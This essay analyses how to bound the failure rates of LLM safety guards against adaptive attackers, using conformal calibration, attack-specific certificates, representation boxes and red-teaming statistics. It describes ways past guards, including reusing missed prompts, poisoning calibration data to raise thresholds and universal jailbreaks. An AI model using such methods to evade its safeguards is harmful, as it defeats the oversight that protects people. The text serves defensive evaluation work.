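A guard that misses 1% of random harmful prompts does not stop someone who has found one of the prompts it misses. Finding one by drawing harmful prompts at random takes 100 tries on average. That prompt then works every time, as long as the guard gives it the same score, and anyone who receives a copy can skip the search. Suppose a service gets 10,000 harmful prompts a month and its guard misses 100 of them. If people then send one successful prompt 500 more times, the guard misses 600 of 10,500, or 5.7%, while its missed-harm rate on randomly drawn harmful prompts is still 1%.

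An attacker may not have to change the text. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) reports that the coverage of conformal answer sets fell from 90% to 74% when a model saw other models unanimously assert a wrong answer.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If each try gets past the guard with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

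| Missed-harm rate per try | 20 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

A guard would have to miss at most about 0.05% of harmful prompts to keep an attacker with 100 independent tries below a 5% chance of success. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence takes about 5,800 harmful calibration texts, and the guard must catch all of them.

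An operator can also limit how many tries an attacker gets. If the service closes an account at the third flag, an attacker with a 5% chance of success per try has only a 14% chance of getting through before the account is closed. The attacker can open more accounts, so the protection depends on how hard that is.

An attacker's tries are rarely independent. Suppose a guard misses every harmful prompt on one subject, which accounts for 5% of harmful prompts, and catches all the others. Someone who rewords a prompt on another subject 20 times will fail every time. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can have a higher chance of success than the table shows, and no formula based on p alone limits how much higher.

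#### A test with up to 100 tries

Jawad and colleagues tested some of their guard prompts this way. They prepared a set of altered versions of each of 30 attacks from the BIPIA test data. They counted an attack as successful if the guard, GPT-4o mini with the prompt under test, allowed at least one of the first N versions.

Guard prompts written by ordinary optimizers did badly. One from MIPROv2 missed 37% of attacks in the single-try test, and attackers with 40 tries per attack got past it 80% of the time. If the tries had been independent, four would have been enough to reach 80%, so versions of the same attack probably tend to succeed or fail together.

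The prompt that CRISP, the study's adaptive search, had certified at a 10% limit held up much better. Its missed-attack rate stayed at or below 0.07 through 100 tries, so at most two of the 30 attacks succeeded. But it also passed only 58% of harmless documents. A guard that blocks so much ordinary text probably blocks most oddly altered text too, so part of its resistance comes from blocking text that harmless users need to get through.

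Jawad and colleagues call the test a diagnostic and do not claim that it certifies anything. Their proof covers one text drawn at random from the same distribution as the certification data, and an attacker with 100 tries violates that assumption. The test also gave every guard the same prepared versions, so the simulated attacker did not react to refusals. It counted an attack as successful once the guard allowed it, without checking whether the altered text still worked on the model behind the guard.

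### False refusals and corrupted calibration data

The bound on false refusals still holds when attackers adapt. The operator calibrates it on harmless texts, and it applies only to harmless texts, whose senders have no reason to look for the guard's weak points. Whatever attackers send, the guard flags the same share of harmless texts until someone changes the threshold or the scorer.

Developers already set thresholds by how often a guard refuses ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes guards that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic chose the thresholds so that the guards refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. In a trial run on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, so even without labels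 we know that it wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of them. Harmful requests of this kind are so rare that nearly all traffic is harmless, which means the false-refusal rate is also at most about 0.05%.

The bound can fail if attackers get their own texts into the harmless calibration set, which can happen when an operator collects harmless examples from live traffic. Suppose the set holds 2,000 real texts and the guard may flag at most 1% of harmless texts, so the mirror rule sets λ just above the 20th-highest score. If attackers add 500 texts with very low scores, λ drops to just above the 25th-highest score, and the guard flags about 1.25% of real harmless texts.

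A more dangerous kind of corruption leaves the false-refusal bound intact. If attackers add just 20 texts to the calibration data that score higher than every real one, and reviewers label them harmless, the threshold λ rises above every real score. The guard then flags almost nothing, so nearly all harmful texts get through.

The harmful calibration set has a similar weakness, which attackers can exploit without fooling any reviewers. Suppose the operator has 500 harmful texts and attackers add 500 blatant ones, correctly labelled harmful. With a 5% limit on missed harmful texts, the threshold rises from the 25th-lowest to the 50th-lowest score, and the guard misses 10% of the original kind of harmful text.

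*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) gives guarantees that hold despite limited corruption of the calibration texts or labels. An operator who knows that at most m of the n harmless texts are fake can get a simple version of this guarantee for false refusals by computing the rank from n − m instead of n. In the example with 500 low-scoring fakes, that restores the 20th-highest score as the threshold. But the operator has to know m, and someone with many accounts could submit more than m fakes.

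Attackers could also tamper with the texts that harmless users send. If someone plants wording that triggers the guard on a web page, the guard may block anyone who asks for a summary of that page. The harmless calibration texts would not include such tampered text.

### Certifying a guard against one specified attack

A limit on missed harm can also hold when attackers adapt, if the operator specifies the whole attack in advance, including how it reacts to refusals. The certificate then applies to complete attacks instead of individual texts. An attack starts from a goal, meaning a harmful request that the attacker wants answered, and makes up to k tries. It can use each response to choose the next try. The loss for a goal is 1 if any try gets through and 0 otherwise.

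The operator proceeds as follows:

1. Fix the attack, the budget k and a list of candidate thresholds.
2. Draw n goals at random, none of which anyone used to build the attack or the guard.
3. At each candidate threshold, run the whole attack on every goal from the beginning, and count the goals for which it succeeds.
4. Apply learn-then-test to the counts, with a correction for the number of thresholds.

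At a fixed threshold, the outcome for one goal depends only on that goal and on the random choices made during its run. The goals are independent draws, so the outcomes are independent, and each attack succeeds with probability R(λ). The number of successes is therefore binomial, and the Clopper–Pearson bound holds for R(λ). The bound holds however the attack adapts, because all the adaptation happens inside a single run. The guarantee for whole conversations works in the same way.

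The operator can't reuse a recording made at another threshold. Suppose an attack succeeded on its third try at λ = 0.7 and the guard would have caught that try at λ = 0.6. The recording ends at the third try, so it doesn't show what the attack would have tried next. A looser threshold can even make an adaptive attack fail, if an early response leads it to waste its remaining tries. The loss may then rise and fall as λ increases, which learn-then-test allows.

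Reruns are unnecessary if the attack sends a fixed list of texts whatever the guard does. The attack then succeeds exactly when the lowest score on the list is below λ, so the operator can record that lowest score for each goal and use the ordinary conformal rule.

#### What this would take for a guard prompt

The proof by Jawad and colleagues still holds if we count a miss when at least one of 100 tries gets through, instead of when the guard misses a single text. But their repeated-try experiment was too small to support such a certificate. The attack succeeded on two of 30 goals, which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 17% on its success rate at 90% confidence. Certifying a limit of 10% with 30 goals would require the attack to fail on every one.

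More goals require more computation. Rerunning the attack on all 903 BIPIA certification attacks for each of 20 candidate prompts, with up to 100 tries each, could take 1.8 million calls to the guard. That is feasible for a guard that needs little compute, but much more would be needed if each try also required a reply from a large model.

The runs must also stay separate. If the attack reuses information from one goal on the next, the outcomes depend on each other and the binomial formula no longer applies. The operator would then have to treat each campaign of goals as one example, and would need many campaigns.

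#### How far such a certificate reaches

A certificate for 100 tries also covers the same attack with 50, because stopping earlier can't add successes. An operator can cover several attacks at once by counting a goal as lost if any of them succeeds. The certificate then covers an attacker who picks the best attack on the list for each goal, provided each attack stays within its own limit on tries.

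The certificate does not cover attacks missing from the list, and people invent new attacks after it is issued. The certified success rate is also an average over goals, so an attacker who only wants to know about one kind of weapon may succeed more often than that rate, unless that kind has its own limit.

### Robust conformal prediction and small changes

Another approach assumes a limit on how much an attacker can change a text, instead of listing specific attacks. Its guarantee covers every attack within that limit, including attacks nobody has thought of. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) started this line of work with images, where an attacker can fool a classifier by changing pixels too slightly for people to notice. On a standard set of small photographs, ordinary conformal sets with a 90% target contained the right label only about 30%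 of the time under attack.

If no permitted change can lower a text's score by more than M, the operator can compute the usual conformal threshold λ from unaltered harmful texts and flag everything that scores λ − M or more. An altered harmful text then gets through only if its original scored below λ, which happens with probability at most α. This bound holds even if the attacker knows the guard completely and tries as often as they like, because it already allows for the worst permitted change.

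M is hard to find. Gendler and colleagues use randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and averages the scores. After a standard transformation, this average can move by at most r/σ, where r is the size of the permitted change to the input and σ is the strength of the noise. If r/σ is 0.25, a threshold of 0.50 on the average score drops to 0.40. If r/σ is 1, it drops to 0.16, and the guard flags much more harmless content.

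The averages come from a finite number of noisy copies, and Gendler and colleagues left a bound on the resulting error to future work. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), later researchers found the formal guarantee invalid. They repaired it, but the corrected method often produced trivial sets, which are too large to be informative, and a guard with the same problem would flag everything.

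#### What happens with text

The general form of the method replaces each loss with the worst loss that any permitted change to the text could cause. This worst loss depends only on the original text, so the losses remain exchangeable and conformal risk control applies. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) builds on this idea. A full certificate proves that no permitted change to a given input can alter the classifier's answer, but it takes many runs of the classifier per input. The paper replaces this certificate with a check that uses one noisy run, calibrated to wrongly approve an input at most 5% of the time on average.

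Their text experiment sorted news articles into four topics. The permitted change was the insertion of a few tokens.

| Inserted tokens | Articles approved by the full certificate | Articles approved by the cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

The measured rate of wrong approvals stayed between 3.3% and 4.5%, so the guarantee held. But with five inserted tokens, even the full certificate covered only about one article in seven.

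Rewording a request usually changes far more than five tokens. Translating it or putting it in a story replaces almost all of the original words. A limit large enough to include such changes would leave almost nothing certified.

Distance in tokens is also a poor measure of meaning. Adding one word can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, or the reverse, so a guard shouldn't always give the same answer to every text within the permitted distance. This problem hardly arises with images, since a photograph of a dog still shows a dog when its pixels are slightly altered.

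The guarantee also assumes that every attack begins with an original text drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the attacker must not control the distribution of clean inputs. An attacker who writes a prompt from scratch has no such original. Even if the plain version of the request counts as the original, the attacker still chooses which request to make.

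### Certifying regions instead of rates

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) avoid measuring distances between texts by working with the guard's internal representations. A typical guard turns a text into a list of numbers, its representation, and converts a weighted sum of them into a score between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues draw a box around the representations of known harmful texts and check whether the guard would flag every point in the box.

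The check is quick. For each number in the representation, the box gives a lowest value l_i and a highest value u_i, and the guard has a weight w_i and a constant b. The lowest weighted sum anywhere in the box is

z_min = Σ min( w_i l_i, w_i u_i ) + b.

The score always rises with the sum, so if the guard flags the point with the lowest sum, it flags the whole box. The result is exact and requires no sampling.

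They trained three guards on top of the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and built the boxes from 10,000 toxic texts. Every configuration failed, with one large box or several smaller ones, and with the usual threshold or a more cautious one. They conclude that the guards have provable safety holes.

A failed box is weaker evidence than it appears. A single box around all 10,000 toxic texts can pass only if a guard flags every text. Some of these texts scored as low as 0.002, so the guards had already missed them, and counting the misses would have shown the same failure. A box can also contain points that correspond to no real text, and the method can't turn a failing point back into words.

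In a second version, Kezins and colleagues fit one or more bell curves to the representations and calculate how much of the fitted distribution the guard would flag. The table lists this figure next to the share of 100 toxic test texts that each guard caught at the same threshold.

| Guard | Toxic test texts caught | Share flagged according to the fitted curves |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 55% |
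| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 80% |

The two figures differ by as much as 31 percentage points, and either one can be higher. Kezins and colleagues call the second a probabilistic certificate, but it holds only if the fitted curves describe the representations correctly, an assumption that a conformal bound doesn't need.

If a box had passed, any text whose representation fell inside it would have triggered the guard, however the attacker wrote the text and however many versions they tried. Conformal methods can't guarantee this. But an attacker would look for harmful texts whose representations lie outside the box, and the method doesn't limit how many of those exist. The box for the Llama guard contained only 23% of the held-out toxic texts. Kezins and colleagues also checked only toxicity and only the final scoring step, so a certificate would not cover how the rest of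 the model turns a text into a representation.

### What red-teaming figures can bound

Developers mostly rely on red-teaming. Anthropic pays people to look for universal jailbreaks, attack strategies that work on most or all questions in a dangerous field. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An answer counted if language models judged that it had at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. An attack was "high-risk" if it worked on more than five of the eight questions.

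The table shows three systems that came before the final one. The first classifies prompts and replies separately, and the second classifies each reply together with its prompt. The third screens all traffic with a lightweight classifier and passes about a tenth of it to a stronger one.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk finds | Finds per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
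| Joint classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage joint classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The joint classifier had about half the rate of finds, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally easy to break per query, the second would get 2 or fewer of the 15 finds by chance about a quarter of the time. This calculation understates the role of chance because it treats queries as independent, while each find came after hours of related attempts by one person. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the third test used different questions and a different payment scheme.

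These rates are closer to a measure of how much work an attacker needs before the first success than to a missed-harm rate. Red-teamers send many exploratory queries, so a system could have very few finds per million queries and still miss many ordinary harmful prompts, or have many finds and miss few such prompts. Red-teamers reported that the four attacks that got all eight questions answered against the separate classifiers took an average of 27 hours to find, and that the only such attack against the joint classifier took 100.

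Over 1,700 hours of red-teaming on the final system produced no attack that got it to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. If red-teamers find such attacks at a constant rate per hour, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 3 per 1,700 hours, or about one per 570 hours. At that upper bound, equally skilled outsiders who spent 10,000 hours on the system would find about 18 attacks on average, and one could be enough to defeat the guard if its finder shared it.

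The weak point is generalizing from paid red-teamers to other attackers. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in nearly full detail. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. A bound calculated from the programme's queries would have been valid for its participants but wrong for the experts.

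Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a prototype had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming but refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* later reported that bug bounty participants had found one universal jailbreak against the first-generation system.

Red-teaming could support a certificate, by the same reasoning as for a specified attack, if each trial were one person working for a fixed number of hours. If an operator drew 59 people at random from the population of likely attackers, gave each 40 hours and saw all of them fail, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of that population would succeed in 40 hours. No developer can draw such a sample, because people who sign up for a paid programme differ from those who want a weapon. The bound would also hold only if attackers worked alone, as the red-teamers did,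 and did not share what they learned.

An attack that gets past the guard doesn't always cause full harm, because disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly when asked normally, 49% under one disguised attack and 32% under another. A certificate for a specified attack could account for this by scoring the detail of the resulting answer as a graded loss between 0 and 1, instead of counting every text that gets past the guard as a complete failure. However, they warn that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce the model's ability less.
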